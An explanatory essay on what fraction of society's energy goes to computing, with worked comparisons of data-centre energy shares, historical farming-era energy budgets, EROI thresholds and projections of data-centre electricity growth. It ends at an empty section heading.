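# How much of a society's energy can go to computing, and what competes for it

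## What the computing share is and how to measure it

The computing share of a society is the fraction of its total energy use that goes to running computers. Food, housing, transport and industry draw on the same supply, so a larger share for computers leaves less for them unless the supply grows. Worldwide the share is still small. Data centres (buildings full of servers, with their cooling and power equipment) used about 0.7% of the energy that humanity drew from nature in 2025, including the fuel burned to generate their electricity. Other figures for the same data centres that year range from 0.3% to 1.7%. All are correct, and most of the spread comes from dividing by different totals.

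The share matters because it is one of three numbers that fix how much computation a society can do. Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, writes the relation as a product:

$$C = f \times P \times \eta$$

Here $C$ is computation per second, $f$ is the computing share, $P$ is the society's total power in watts, and $\eta$ is compute efficiency, the number of operations that the machines perform per joule of energy. (The title refers to the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev, who ranked civilisations by their total power.)

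Of the three terms, the share $f$ has the least room to grow. Raising it from 0.7% to 100%, which would leave no energy even for food, would increase it by a factor of about 150. Efficiency has already improved by much more. *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales* (Gurses, 2026) estimates that the energy per logic operation has fallen about 500 billion-fold since 1950. But the share is the term to look at when asking what computing competes with, because a larger share might take energy away from uses such as heating, and a more efficient chip does not.

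### Watts, joules and kilowatt-hours

A joule is a quantity of energy, and a watt is a rate of one joule per second. A kilowatt-hour is the energy delivered by a thousand watts over an hour, or 3.6 million joules. World statistics mostly use terawatt-hours (TWh, a billion kilowatt-hours) for electricity and exajoules (EJ, 10^18 joules, about 278 TWh) for energy of all kinds.

The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that data centres used 485 TWh of electricity, or 1.75 EJ, in 2025. Averaged over the 8,760 hours in a year, that is a draw of 55 gigawatts (GW).

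Gigawatts cause some confusion because people use them both for average draw and for capacity, the most that equipment could draw or supply. Infobae's *La capacidad eléctrica mundial crecerá más del doble en la próxima década* (2026) makes this distinction for power stations, and it applies to data centres too. According to TRT Haber's *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı*, the IEA puts the capacity of the world's data centres at 120 GW in 2026, more than twice their average draw the year before. Some of the difference is a year's growth, and much of the rest is presumably unused capacity, since operators install servers gradually and often ask for a larger grid connection than they need at first. Multiplying 120 GW by the hours in a year gives about 1,050 TWh, more than double what data centres used in 2025.

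### The 2025 figure, worked five ways

Energy changes form on its way to the user, and the total differs at each stage. Primary energy is energy as people take it from nature, such as coal, crude oil, gas, the heat of a reactor or the output of a dam. Final energy is what reaches the user, such as petrol in the tank or electricity at the meter. Electricity is only one kind of final energy, but data centres run almost entirely on it, so their share is largest when measured against electricity alone.

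| Base | World total in 2025 | Data centres' share |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity consumption | 28,600 TWh | 1.7% |
| Electricity generation | 31,800 TWh | 1.5% |
| Final energy | about 450 EJ | 0.4% |
| Primary energy, data centres counted at the meter | 600 EJ | 0.3% |
| Primary energy, with the fuel for their electricity | 600 EJ | 0.7% |

Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) uses the generation figure as its base. The consumption figure comes from the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026). Generation is about a tenth larger than consumption, mainly because power stations use some of their own output and transmission and distribution lose some more, which Gurses puts at 6.5%.

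Electricity makes up 23% of final energy, according to Infobae. Data centres used 1.7% of that electricity, or 0.4% of all final energy. The figure of 450 EJ for total final energy is also calculated from the 23% share.

Computing's share of primary energy is harder to calculate. The *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026*, from the Energy Institute, a professional body in London, gives a total just above 600 EJ. Dividing 1.75 EJ by 600 EJ gives 0.3%, but this compares electricity with raw fuel. Most power stations burn fuel and lose well over half of its energy as heat, which the 600 EJ includes and the 1.75 EJ does not.

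The correction is the primary-energy factor, the units of primary energy needed to deliver one unit of electricity. Gurses derives a value of 2.3 for the world in 2025, assuming that fossil-fuel plants turn 38% of their fuel's energy into electricity, nuclear plants 33% and plants that burn wood or waste 30%. Each unit of electricity generated by hydropower, wind or solar counts as one unit of primary energy, with no allowance for uncaptured sunlight or wind.

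According to the IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026), about 57 of every 100 units of electricity generated in 2025 came from fossil fuels, 9 from nuclear power and 34 from renewables. At those efficiencies, the 57 units took 150 units of fuel, and the 9 took 27 units of reactor heat. Counting all renewables at their output adds 34, for a rough total of 211 units of energy used. After losses on the wires, 93.5 units of electricity are delivered, so the ratio is 2.26. Including the fuel burned in wood and waste plants raises it to about 2.3.

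The 55 GW that data centres drew at the meter therefore required about 130 GW of primary power, which is 0.7% of the world's average of 19,000 GW. Other plausible efficiencies would put the ratio of primary to metered power between 2.2 and 2.5, which changes the share by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Using a different estimate of world primary energy changes it by about as much. Bayern Innovativ's *IEA sees rising demand for electricity worldwide* (2026) gives the IEA's total for 2025 as 655 EJ, which makes the share 0.6%.

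Computing uses 0.4% of final energy, but its share of fuel comes closer to measuring what a society gives up when it runs a server. Final energy counts a joule of electricity the same as a joule of petrol, even though burning coal to generate electricity loses far more energy than refining oil.

On that basis, computing's share also depends on how the electricity is generated. On the same assumptions, a grid run entirely on hydropower, wind and sun would have a factor of about 1.07, and one run entirely on fossil fuels about 2.8. If a grid switched from fossil fuels to renewables, the share of a fixed primary supply used by the same servers doing the same work would fall by more than half. The factor also changes over time. Gurses uses 3.5 for 1950, because steam plants were less efficient and the wires lost more. A comparison across decades or countries therefore needs the factor for each.

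### Why 0.24% and 0.7% are nearly the same finding

Sharma gives the data-centre share of primary energy as 0.24% for 2024, and Gurses gives 0.7% for 2025. Most of this nearly threefold difference comes from how they count energy. Sharma divides 415 TWh of delivered electricity (1.49 EJ) by 620 EJ of primary energy, without counting the fuel used to generate that electricity. Multiplying by 2.3 to include the fuel raises the 2024 share to about 0.55%. The rest of the difference comes from 17% growth in data-centre electricity and a slightly smaller estimate of the world total.

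The same omission matters more when efficiency is one of the factors being multiplied. Engineers measure a computer's efficiency at the plug. El Capitan, an American supercomputer that led the world ranking through 2025, drew 29.7 megawatts of electricity while performing 1.81 × 10^18 calculations per second, or about 61 billion per joule. Gurses counts the fuel and puts the same machine's power at 68 megawatts, or about 27 billion calculations per joule. Either efficiency figure is usable if it is multiplied by power measured at the same stage, whether electricity or fuel.

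Sharma estimates that the world could perform 2 × 10^25 operations per second if it used all its energy for computing. This multiplies humanity's primary power, 2 × 10^13 watts, by 10^12 operations per joule of electrical input, a round figure for AI hardware in ordinary use. The estimate is too high because most of that power comes from coal, oil and gas, and converting the total to electricity at today's average losses would leave about 43% of it. That lowers the ceiling to roughly 9 × 10^24 operations per second.

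There are two consistent ways to keep the books. One is to count the fuel in $f$ and put the factor into the formula:

$$C = \frac{f \times P \times \eta}{2.3}$$

In this version, $f$ can in principle reach 100%. The other option is to count $f$ at the meter, as Sharma does to get 0.24%. The original formula then gives the right answer for 2024, since $f \times P$ is the 47 GW that data centres drew that year. But on today's grid, a share counted at the meter cannot exceed about 43%, and the range Sharma considers plausible in the long run extends to 50%.

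The slip hardly matters for Sharma's purposes, because the paper's final results, in human-brain equivalents, are uncertain by a factor of 30 to 100. But it matters a good deal for deciding how much energy a society can spare. Someone who reads 10% of primary energy as 10% delivered to the plug will overestimate the electricity available for computing by more than a factor of two.

### What counts as computing

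The 485 TWh covers the whole data centre. According to the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*, servers account for about 60% of the electricity on average, storage for about 5% and networking equipment inside the building for up to 5%. Cooling takes from 7% at efficient sites run by the largest operators to over 30% at companies' own less efficient sites. Counting only the servers would cut the share of primary energy from 0.7% to 0.4%. Including cooling seems more sensible, since the chips would fail without it and nobody would otherwise use that energy.

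Cooling is easy to subtract twice, though. Sharma's figure of 10^12 operations per joule already allows for cooling, but the paper's estimate for 2024 also divides data-centre power by 1.3 to remove the building's overhead, which lowers the estimate by up to a quarter.

About a third of this electricity goes to data centres built mainly for artificial intelligence. Our World in Data, working from IEA figures, assigns 155 TWh to these and the other 330 TWh to data centres that handle email, video, banking and similar services. AI's share of primary energy is 0.1% if we count only the electricity the data centres use, and 0.2% if we count the fuel used to generate it.

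The largest difference between the main statistics is whether they include cryptocurrency mining, in which computers compete to solve puzzles for newly issued coins. The Energy Institute reports 788 TWh for data centres in 2025, 60% more than the IEA. Its figure comes from the data company S&P Global and includes mining, while the IEA's does not. Our World in Data puts mining at 150 to 200 TWh, which would explain between half and two-thirds of the gap. The remaining 100 to 150 TWh probably reflects method. S&P starts from the capacity of the buildings and assumes how much of it their owners use, while the IEA tries to estimate the equipment's consumption more directly. Neither publishes enough detail for an outsider to judge which figure is more accurate.

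Cryptocurrency miners' machines are computers, so a strict reading of "running computers" would include them. Adding them to the IEA's count raises the share of primary energy to about 0.9%. Using the Energy Institute's number gives 1.1%.

Both data-centre totals also omit the networks that carry data between buildings. Gurses puts the electricity use of the internet's networks at about 34 GW in 2021, which would add another 0.4% of primary energy. Phones, laptops and desktop machines are missing from both totals too. Their combined use is hard to estimate, but it could be large. If five billion people each ran devices that averaged ten watts around the clock, the total would be 50 GW, not far short of what all the data centres use. With mining, networks and that guess for devices included, computing's share of primary energy in 2025 would be around 2%.

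Making the chips adds little to computing's energy use. A chip plant processes silicon discs called wafers, and Gurses puts the electricity for one advanced wafer at 5.0 billion joules, or 11.6 billion joules of primary energy. A large plant that processes 100,000 wafers a month draws 0.44 GW of primary power. About 30 such plants would draw a tenth as much as data centres do.

The contrast between the electricity used to make a chip and to run it is sharper for a single processor. One wafer has room for about 86 of Nvidia's Hopper processors, a common type in AI data centres, so making each one takes 16 kilowatt-hours if none are lost to defects or to the wafer's round edge. A server with eight of these processors draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, so at full load each processor, with its part of the server, uses as much electricity in 13 hours as the plant used to make it. This excludes memory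 chips, packaging, the rest of the server and the construction of the plant. Even if including them made the figure 50 times larger, the processor would use that much electricity in under a month at full load. A phone that is idle most of the time would take far longer to match the electricity used to make it.

The computing share includes only the energy used to run computers. The energy used by chip plants is counted under manufacturing. Those plants have to grow if the share is to rise quickly, so manufacturing's total will include some of the energy that computing needs.

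### Shares of growth and shares of countries

Some percentages quoted for data centres are much larger than these, often because they are shares of the growth in electricity demand rather than of the total. According to the IEA, the world's electricity demand rose by about 800 TWh in 2025. Data centres accounted for 70 TWh, or 9%, of that increase, but 1.7% of total demand. In the United States they accounted for about half of the increase, although Our World in Data puts their share of all American electricity at 5%.

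The two measures are connected. If computing keeps taking the same fraction of each year's growth, its average share creeps towards that fraction, but slowly. Suppose data centres went on taking 9% of new electricity until world consumption had doubled, which at 2025's growth rate would need about 23 years. Their share of the total would then be a little over 5%. (By 2030 the same arithmetic gives just under 3%, close to the IEA's central projection.)

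Growth also complicates the primary-energy factor, because 2.3 is an average over all power stations, old and new. In 2025, renewables and nuclear power together grew by more than the entire increase in electricity supply. By that reasoning, the new data centres required hardly any extra fuel, and the right factor is close to 1 for those that ran on new wind and solar power. But coal and gas plants would presumably have cut back further without the data centres, which would make the right factor about 2.8. Choosing between these factors means guessing what grid operators would have done otherwise, which can't be measured.

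National shares vary even more than shares of growth. According to Our World in Data, data centres use 1.6% of electricity in Europe as a whole and more than 20% in Ireland. In the American state of Virginia, they use over a quarter. These shares also depend on the source of the estimate. BOFIT's *Weekly Review 28/2026* (2026), from a research institute at the Bank of Finland, uses the Energy Institute's broader count and puts the American share at 7% of generation.

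A small country can reach such figures because its servers can work for customers across a continent, while it imports much of its steel, fertiliser and clothing from places that used their own energy to make them. The world as a whole can't import goods to save energy in this way. Data centres' share of electricity is also larger than their share of all energy. In a country where electricity made up 23% of final energy, as it does worldwide, data centres that used 20% of the electricity would be using less than 5% of the final energy.

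## Farming societies, where food, fodder and firewood took most of the energy

The world's energy supply now averages about 2,300 watts per person. The economic historian Paolo Malanima estimates that in 1800–20 people used no more than 10,000 kilocalories each per day, or less than 500 watts, mostly as food, firewood and fodder. Societies with so little energy had to spend most of it on staying alive, and their records show how much was left for other uses.

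Energy totals for farming societies include food and fodder because muscles did most of the mechanical work. Leaving them out would remove about half the total. Modern energy statistics omit food, which makes little difference now because people eat 2,500 to 3,500 kilocalories a day, while most rich countries use 50,000 to 150,000 per person in other forms. Historians count fodder only for working animals, since meat and milk from other animals are already counted as human food.

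### An English energy budget

The shares below come from one of the longest series, which covers England and Wales. The historian E. A. Wrigley published it in a column for the economics site VoxEU.

| Source of energy | 1561–70 | 1700–9 | 1850–9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 23% | 16% | 4% |
| Feed for draught animals | 32% | 19% | 3% |
| Firewood | 33% | 13% | 0.1% |
| Wind and water | 1% | 1% | 1% |
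| Coal | 11% | 50% | 92% |
| Total, in terajoules (10^12 joules) a year | 65,130 | 168,940 | 1,835,300 |

England had about 3 million people in 1561, and Wales perhaps another 400,000. Total energy use in the 1560s therefore works out at roughly 19 billion joules per person per year, or an average of 610 watts. Food accounted for about 140 watts, animal feed 200, firewood 200, coal 65, and wind and water 7.

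The food figure may be too high. It implies about 2,900 kilocalories a day, but Harris et al. (2014) report a reconstruction by Stephen Broadberry and colleagues in which average consumption peaked at 2,467 in the 1380s and did not reach that level again until the 1860s. If the reconstruction is right, food's share in the 1560s was 20% or less.

Firewood use varied far more than food consumption, mainly with the climate. Malanima puts typical Italian consumption at 1.5 to 2 kilograms per person per day, which at 3,000 kilocalories a kilogram is one and a half to two times the energy in a person's food. Sicilians burned barely 1 kilogram. People in central and north-western Europe burned 2 to 4 kilograms, counting coal and peat as their equivalent in wood, and people in nineteenth-century Sweden burned 7 to 8. A Swede's fuel alone came to over 1,000 watts, well above the total energy use of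 a person in Tudor England. Most of the extra fuel was presumably burned to get through the winter, so a high total did not mean that a society had energy to spare.

Wind and water supplied little energy overall, although a single mill could do a lot of work. Malanima gives the example of a 3-horsepower watermill that runs ten hours a day and captures 70% of the energy in the falling water. The water delivers about 27,000 kilocalories a day to the wheel, as much as nine people eat. Some historians instead count the fuel a modern mill would need for the same output, which makes the figure five or six times larger. Even by that method, wind and water would have provided only about 6% of English energy in the 1560s.

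### What remained for other work

In most places, obtaining food, fodder and firewood took up more than half of all economic activity, according to Kander, Malanima and Warde (2013), in *Power to the People*, a history of European energy since 1500. Food and fodder must have accounted for nearly all of this. Firewood was still Italy's main energy source in the mid-nineteenth century, but by 1911 Malanima values all the wood that Italians burned at less than 1% of national income. (The wood that peasants gathered for themselves is hard to count or to price.)

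Workforce estimates also show most people in farming. The economic historian Robert Allen estimates that about three-quarters of England's population was in agriculture in 1500. Broadberry and colleagues estimate a little under 60% of workers for the 1520s. Many villagers both farmed and wove cloth, which presumably explains some of the gap.

That left between a quarter and two-fifths of the people for other work, including crafts, trade, building, armies, the church and scholarship. If they ate as much as farmers did, their food was 6% to 10% of the country's energy. Wind and water added another 1%. Counting the fuel that smiths and brewers burned and the feed of carthorses would raise the figure, but much of what craftsmen made, such as ploughs and barns, was used in farming. A fair guess is that between a tenth and a fifth of the energy supported work other than farming and heating homes.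 Scholars and clerks would have used a very small part of that.

This share was hard to increase because food, fodder and wood all needed land. Kander and colleagues point out that without draught animals to feed, much larger areas could have grown firewood. Sheep raised for wool also took land, and Thomas More complained in the sixteenth century that sheep were eating up men. Iron put even more pressure on land because smelters needed charcoal, and by Malanima's conversion figures, making one unit of energy in charcoal took 2.3 units in wood. Wrigley calculates in the VoxEU column that making iron with charcoal on the scale of the mid-nineteenth century would have required covering all of Britain with woodland.

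Adam Smith and David Ricardo concluded that growth had to stop eventually. Labour and capital could increase, but land could not, so any increase in the harvest would have to come from poorer soil or from more work on the same soil. Their reasoning was sound for an economy that ran on each year's plant growth. Plants capture less than 0.5% of the sunlight that falls on them, and no one then knew how to raise that share by much.

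### Energy return on investment

Land set a limit on how much energy a farming society could obtain. The effort of obtaining it set another, which researchers measure by energy return on investment: the energy obtained divided by the energy spent obtaining it. If the return is $R$, then each unit obtained costs $1/R$ units, and the fraction left for other uses is

$$1 - \frac{1}{R}$$

| Return ($R$) | Goes back into obtaining energy | Left for other uses | Needed to have 1 unit left |
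|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 91% | 9% | 11 units |
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 2 units |
| 5 | 20% | 80% | 1.25 units |
| 10 | 10% | 90% | 1.11 units |
| 20 | 5% | 95% | 1.05 units |
| 50 | 2% | 98% | 1.02 units |

Medieval English farmers typically harvested about four grains of wheat for each one they sowed, so they had to keep a quarter of the harvest for seed. Raising the yield to eight grains would have cut that share to an eighth, freeing another eighth of the harvest to eat or sell. Doubling the yield again, to sixteen, would have freed only another sixteenth.

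For England in the 1560s, the energy return $R$ was roughly 2 to 3, depending on what counts as an energy input. If all the draught animals and three-quarters of the people worked at obtaining food, fodder and fuel, their feed and food came to about 32,000 terajoules, half of the 65,000 that the country used, so $R$ is 2. But eating is also one of the things people want energy for, and if only the animals' feed counts as an input, $R$ is 3.1.

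In the 1850s, England and Wales burned 1.69 million terajoules of coal a year, while their people and draught animals consumed 118,000 terajoules of food and feed. Even if all these people and animals had worked in the mines, the coal would have supplied 14 times the energy they ate, ignoring the coal that the mines' own steam engines burned. Miners were only a few per cent of the workforce, so nearly everyone else could do something other than obtain fuel, as long as farmers could feed them.

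### Whether there is a minimum return

Any society needs an energy return on investment (EROI) above 1, or it would use more energy than it obtained. *What is the Minimum EROI that a Sustainable Society Must Have?* (2010), Resilience's serialised version of a 2009 paper by Charles Hall, Stephen Balogh and David Murphy, argues that a modern society needs a good deal more. They began with American oil at the wellhead and added the energy for refining and transporting it, and for building and maintaining the vehicles and roads that make it useful. They estimated that society must extract about 3 units of oil to put one unit to use in driving, so the return at the wellhead has to be at least 3. They guessed, without calculating it, that a civilisation with schools, medicine and art would need about 5.

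The main weakness of the 3:1 figure is its treatment of cars and roads. People want oil largely so that they can drive, but Hall and colleagues count much of the energy needed to provide cars and roads as energy used to supply oil. As with the Tudor farmer's dinner, the minimum changes depending on whether an item is counted as part of supplying energy or as a use of it. The figure also applies to only one way of living. Tudor England built ships and filled theatres on a return that was probably below 3:1, though most of its people farmed and few lived well.

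A second estimate is based on money. In *Energy expenditure, economic growth, and the minimum EROI of society*, Fizaine and Court (2016) traced American and world spending on energy from 1850 to 2012. For the United States between 1960 and 2010, where they could also allow for investment, population and unemployment, they found that the economy tended to shrink when energy spending exceeded 11% of national income. They converted this ceiling into a minimum return of about 11:1, based on how much energy the economy uses per dollar of output. A cruder method, which assumes that a dollar spent on producing energy requires as much energy as the average dollar, gives a return of about 9:1, because 11% of the supply then goes back into obtaining energy.

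Fizaine and Court's statistical tests also suggest that changes in energy spending came before changes in growth, and not the other way round. This is evidence about timing, and other factors could have caused part of the slowdown, such as the steep interest rate rises by central banks after the oil shocks of the 1970s. The ceiling also doesn't look like a general law, because the American economy grew by nearly 4% a year between 1870 and 1913, and Fizaine and Court class the whole period from 1850 to 1945 as one of high energy spending.

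*Energy, EROI and quality of life*, by Lambert, Hall and colleagues, compared countries' energy returns and energy use with measures of living standards such as literacy, underweight children and access to clean water. It found no further improvement above a return of 20:1, or above 150 billion joules per person per year (about 4,800 watts). But these are correlations, and a rich country can afford both good schools and high-quality fuel. A later paper, Court's *An estimation of different minimum exergy return ratios required for society* (2019), counts only the part of energy that can do useful work. It suggests that the minimum return a society needs has been fairly stable since the 1970s while actual returns have fallen, which might explain some of the slowdown in world economic growth. Court adds that testing this would require better estimates of past returns.

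All these thresholds are averages over many fuels and depend on which energy inputs the researcher counts. Court and Fizaine (2023), in *EROI minimum et croissance économique*, warn that the concept seems simple but is difficult to use in practice. The steep fall in available energy at low returns is called the net energy cliff, and the International Society for BioPhysical Economics' *Is there such a thing as a “net energy cliff”?* (2017) describes research on what happens to societies near it. Murphy points out in *The Energy Return on Investment threshold* that much above 8, the return has little effect on how much energy is left. Going from 8 to 16 frees another 6% of the supply, while going from 2 to 4 frees 25%.

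### American horses and the land that fed them

In 1915 the United States had about 26 million horses and mules, close to its peak. Most worked on farms, and the rest pulled wagons in towns. The US Department of Agriculture estimated that they ate the crops from about 90 million acres, roughly a quarter of the cropland farmers harvested. They also grazed on pasture.

The horses competed for land, taking a quarter of the harvested area but a much smaller share of the country's energy. If each animal ate 100 million joules a day, a plausible ration for a working horse, together they consumed about 1 exajoule a year. That was about 5% of American energy use, most of which already came from coal.

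Farmers began buying tractors in large numbers during the First World War, while cars and lorries replaced horses in towns. By 1960 only about 3 million horses and mules remained on farms, and the cropland that fed them had shrunk to around 5 million acres. The change took more than 40 years because tractors were expensive, early models were poor at weeding between rows of crops, and farmers who already owned healthy horses had little reason to replace them quickly.

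Farmers switched most of the 85 million acres to crops for sale, including feed for cattle, pigs and chickens. Those who had grown oats and hay for town horses lost their customers and had to plant something else. The extra output helped to keep farm prices low between the wars, and the federal government later paid farmers to leave some land idle. More recently, part of the maize crop has supplied transport again, with distilleries now turning more than a third of it into ethanol, mostly for cars.

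The fuel for American tractors came from oil wells, so Americans did not have to eat less or heat their homes less to supply it. American oil production grew about ninefold between 1915 and 1960. Farms became dependent on oil, and today's food system uses more energy than its food contains.

### Whether people made room by eating less

English people ate somewhat less as coal took over. According to Wrigley's figures in VoxEU, the energy in the country's food rose 4.6-fold between the 1560s and the 1850s while England's population rose 5.5-fold, so food energy per person fell by about a sixth. If nothing else had changed, that drop would have lowered food's share of all energy from 23% to about 20%.

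The share fell to 4% because the total grew 28-fold. Smaller meals account for about 3 percentage points of the 19-point fall, and cheap coal for nearly all the rest. Much of the new energy went into things people could barely afford before. Artificial light is an extreme case. Kander and colleagues cite Roger Fouquet and Peter Pearson's estimate that the average Briton now uses 6,500 times as much of it as in 1800.

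Energy production now makes up less than 10% of income in most modern economies. Kander and colleagues argue that this small share is what allows people to put their labour and capital into other things, which would have to shrink if energy became hard to obtain again. They disagree with economists who take the small share as a sign that energy no longer matters much to growth, and with Robert Solow's 1974 argument that an economy could in principle progress without natural resources.

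## Where the world's energy goes now, and how fast computing is growing

Industry used nearly 40% of the world's final energy in 2024, and transport and buildings used around 30% each, according to the IEA's *How and where is energy used?*. The industrial figure includes the oil, gas and coal that factories use as raw material, for example to make plastics. A breakdown for 2022 from the IEA (2025) lists raw material separately. The amounts in the table are the 2022 percentages multiplied by the 2024 total of about 450 EJ.

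| Use | Share of final energy | Amount | Main purposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 30% | 135 EJ | Heat for making steel, cement and chemicals; electric motors |
| Transport | 28% | 126 EJ | Petrol and diesel for cars and lorries; fuel for ships and planes |
| Homes | 20% | 90 EJ | Heating, hot water, cooking, appliances, cooling |
| Shops, offices and public buildings | 8% | 36 EJ | Heating, cooling, lighting, data centres |
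| Raw material | 10% | 45 EJ | Plastics, fertiliser, asphalt |
| Other | 4% | 18 EJ | Farming, forestry, fishing and unspecified uses |

Data centres' 1.75 EJ is about 5% of the energy that shops, offices and public buildings use.

About three-quarters of industry's energy goes to energy-intensive plants such as steelworks, mostly for processes that need heat above 500°C. In rich countries, cars use about 65% of road transport energy and lorries use most of the rest, according to the IEA. Homes in those countries use about 70% of their energy to heat rooms and water. People in poorer countries use less than a quarter as much energy for this, the IEA finds, partly because many live in warm places and partly because they can't afford more.

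Air conditioning is still a minor use of energy in rich countries' homes, yet the IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2026*, published in November, finds that cooling is overtaking heating worldwide. This is probably because the outlook measures energy differently. Evans (2026), writing for the climate publication Carbon Brief, notes that it is the first World Energy Outlook to focus on useful energy, meaning the heat, cold or motion that people get. An air conditioner can remove about three joules of heat for each joule of electricity it uses, while a gas boiler delivers slightly less heat than its fuel contains. Cooling is therefore much larger when measured as useful energy than when measured by the electricity it uses.

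### Food

Food has no row of its own because the energy it uses is counted across all the rows. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) estimated in *Energy-Smart Food for People and Climate* (2011) that food took about 30% of the world's final energy, or 95 EJ a year. That includes making fertiliser, running tractors and fishing boats, and processing, transporting, refrigerating and cooking food. Farming and fishing themselves use about a fifth of food's total. Processing and transport use more energy than cooking in rich countries, while cooking uses the most in poor countries. The estimate is old, but the FAO gave the same share in a 2021 report with the International Renewable Energy Agency.

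Food therefore remains one of the largest claims on the world's energy, at more than 50 times what data centres use. (The shares for Tudor England aren't directly comparable, because they count the energy in the food itself.)

Food could take less energy without anyone eating less. Hundreds of millions of households cook over open fires or simple stoves that waste most of the heat. WAM's *Making buildings more efficient offers a major opportunity* (2026) describes an IEA plan that would cut the energy intensity of buildings by 25% by 2035, with a quarter of that cut coming from cleaner cooking. That would save a great deal of energy, but much of it would be firewood in villages far from any data centre.

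### Why most of this energy cannot run computers soon

Servers need electricity, which makes up 23% of final energy, so computing would have only that share even if data centres took all the electricity. To give computing a larger share, people would have to generate more electricity, either from new sources or from the fuels that now go into vehicles, boilers and furnaces.

If those fuels were diverted to power stations, only part of the electricity would be available for computers, because the machines that replace the old ones need electricity too. Suppose electric cars replace petrol cars that were burning 100 units of petrol. The electric cars need about 30 units of electricity to cover the same distance. A power station that burned the saved oil at 38% efficiency would deliver about 35 units after transmission losses, leaving about 5 for computers. The most efficient turbines, at around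 55%, would leave about 20.

Steel is harder still, because the coal in a blast furnace supplies heat and its carbon also strips the oxygen out of iron ore. Steelmakers can use hydrogen instead, but making the hydrogen and melting the iron take roughly 3.5 megawatt-hours of electricity per tonne of steel. Blast furnaces produce about 1.3 billion tonnes of steel a year, so replacing them all would take about 4,500 TWh a year, or nine times what data centres used in 2025.

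Electricity's share of final energy has recently grown by about half a percentage point a year, according to the IEA's *Energy Efficiency 2025* (2025). The share reaches 29% in 2035 in the Stated Policies Scenario of the *World Energy Outlook 2026*, which includes firmly developed government policies even if they are not yet in force. Hindustan Times' *IEA says solar could beat coal by 2035* (2026) gives the regional increases as 32% to 43% in China, 25% to 29% in the United States, and 12% to 15% in Africa.

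Technology is only part of what holds electricity's share down. The IEA calculates that a share of about 33% would already be cost-effective with today's equipment (Das 2026, *Cost-effective electrification could raise electricity share to 35 per cent by 2035*). At half a percentage point a year, reaching that share would take 20 years. Industrial plants last for decades, and many countries tax electricity more heavily than gas, which discourages households from switching. At the UN climate talks in November 2026, governments failed to adopt a goal of 35% by 2035.

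Raising electricity's share of energy use raises the limit on computing, but much of the new supply will go to electric machines that replace fuel-burning ones. In the Stated Policies Scenario, the world generates 11,600 TWh more electricity in 2035 than in 2025, an increase of 36%. Transport's electricity use more than triples, while buildings use about 35% more and industry about a quarter more.

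### How fast data centres are growing

Data centres used 17% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, while the world's total electricity use rose by 3%. Consumption at data centres built mainly for AI rose by 50%, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. This happened even though the energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year. Simple text answers now use so little energy that replacing every conventional internet search with one would take less than 4 TWh a year. But more people are using AI, and for tasks that need more energy. Generating video, reasoning through a problem or running an AI agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer.

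Earlier in 2026 the IEA projected that data centres would use 950 TWh of electricity in 2030. Its November outlook raises this to 1,000 TWh, with AI-focused data centres accounting for about 75% of the increase, according to Asianet Newsable (2026). Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030* gives the agency's forecast for total electricity consumption that year as 33,600 TWh, so data centres would use about 3% of the world's electricity. That is roughly 0.8% of final energy, or 1.2% of primary energy including the fuel burned to generate the electricity. To reach 1,000 TWh, data centres' use has to grow by nearly 16% a year, only slightly slower than in 2025.

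Other uses add far more to electricity demand than data centres do. Buildings accounted for nearly 45% of the 800 TWh increase in world demand in 2025, according to the IEA's *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand*. That share includes 70 TWh from data centres. Other uses in buildings added about 290 TWh, four times as much as data centres. Transport added over 80 TWh, and industry added most of the rest. Electric vehicles' consumption rose by 38%, more than twice as fast as data centres', according to the IEA's *Demand for all fuels and technologies grew in 2025*.

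Cooling added little to electricity demand in 2025 because India and South-East Asia had milder weather than the year before, but over the next decade it will probably add more than data centres. UA.News' *Demand for cooling buildings surpasses heating demand for first time* reports the IEA's projection that cooling will use an extra 1,700 TWh of electricity by 2035, or about 170 TWh more each year. Data centres would add about 100 TWh a year up to 2030. If heat waves become more frequent and severe, cooling could add 2,400 TWh, and the additional 700 TWh is more than all data centres used in 2025. In developing countries other than China, fewer than one in five households that experience high temperatures have an air conditioner.

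The IEA calculates in *Energy Efficiency 2025* that if every air conditioner sold since 2019 had been the most efficient available, the electricity saved would have matched all the growth in data-centre demand over the same period.

### What the 2025 growth rates would lead to

If data centres kept growing by 17% a year and total electricity use by 3%, their share would rise from 1.7% to 10% in about 14 years:

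$$t = \frac{\ln(10/1.7)}{\ln(1.17/1.03)} \approx 14 \text{ years}$$

This calculation is not a forecast, and its result depends heavily on the growth rates. The IEA's projection implies that data centres' electricity use will grow 16% a year, while the IEA expects all electricity use to grow 3.6% a year. At those rates, data centres would reach 10% of all electricity use in about 16 years. If their growth slowed to 10% a year, it would take about 30 years.

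If electricity use kept growing at 2025 rates, data centres would use about 4,400 TWh of the world's 43,000 TWh of electricity in 2039. That would be about 3% of final energy, assuming electricity's share of final energy had risen to 31% by then. Data centres would also account for half of that year's growth in electricity use, as they already do in the United States.

If total electricity kept growing at 3% a year and data centres' use at 17%, data centres would take all of the growth once their share reached 3/17, or about 18%, roughly 18 years from now. Until then, everyone else's total consumption could also rise, although people may still go without electricity that they would otherwise have used. After that, other uses would have to shrink for data centres to keep growing at 17%. Faster growth in total electricity would raise the 18% threshold, to 29% if the total grew at 5% a year.

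The 2026 energy crisis offers a little evidence of who cuts back when supplies are short. After the Strait of Hormuz closed, cutting off much of the Gulf's oil and gas, the IEA expected total energy demand to stop growing in 2026 and final energy use to fall slightly, according to Rinnovabili's *Efficienza energetica 2026* (2026). Electricity use was still on course to grow by 3.6%. But consumers in Bangladesh and Pakistan, which rely on imported gas, had to cut back, while data centres helped to push up consumption in the United States, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* (2026).

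This is a weak test, because US wholesale electricity prices barely changed and US data centres were not bidding for the same gas. But it does show that computing's share can rise quickly when the total stays flat.

### What limits the speed

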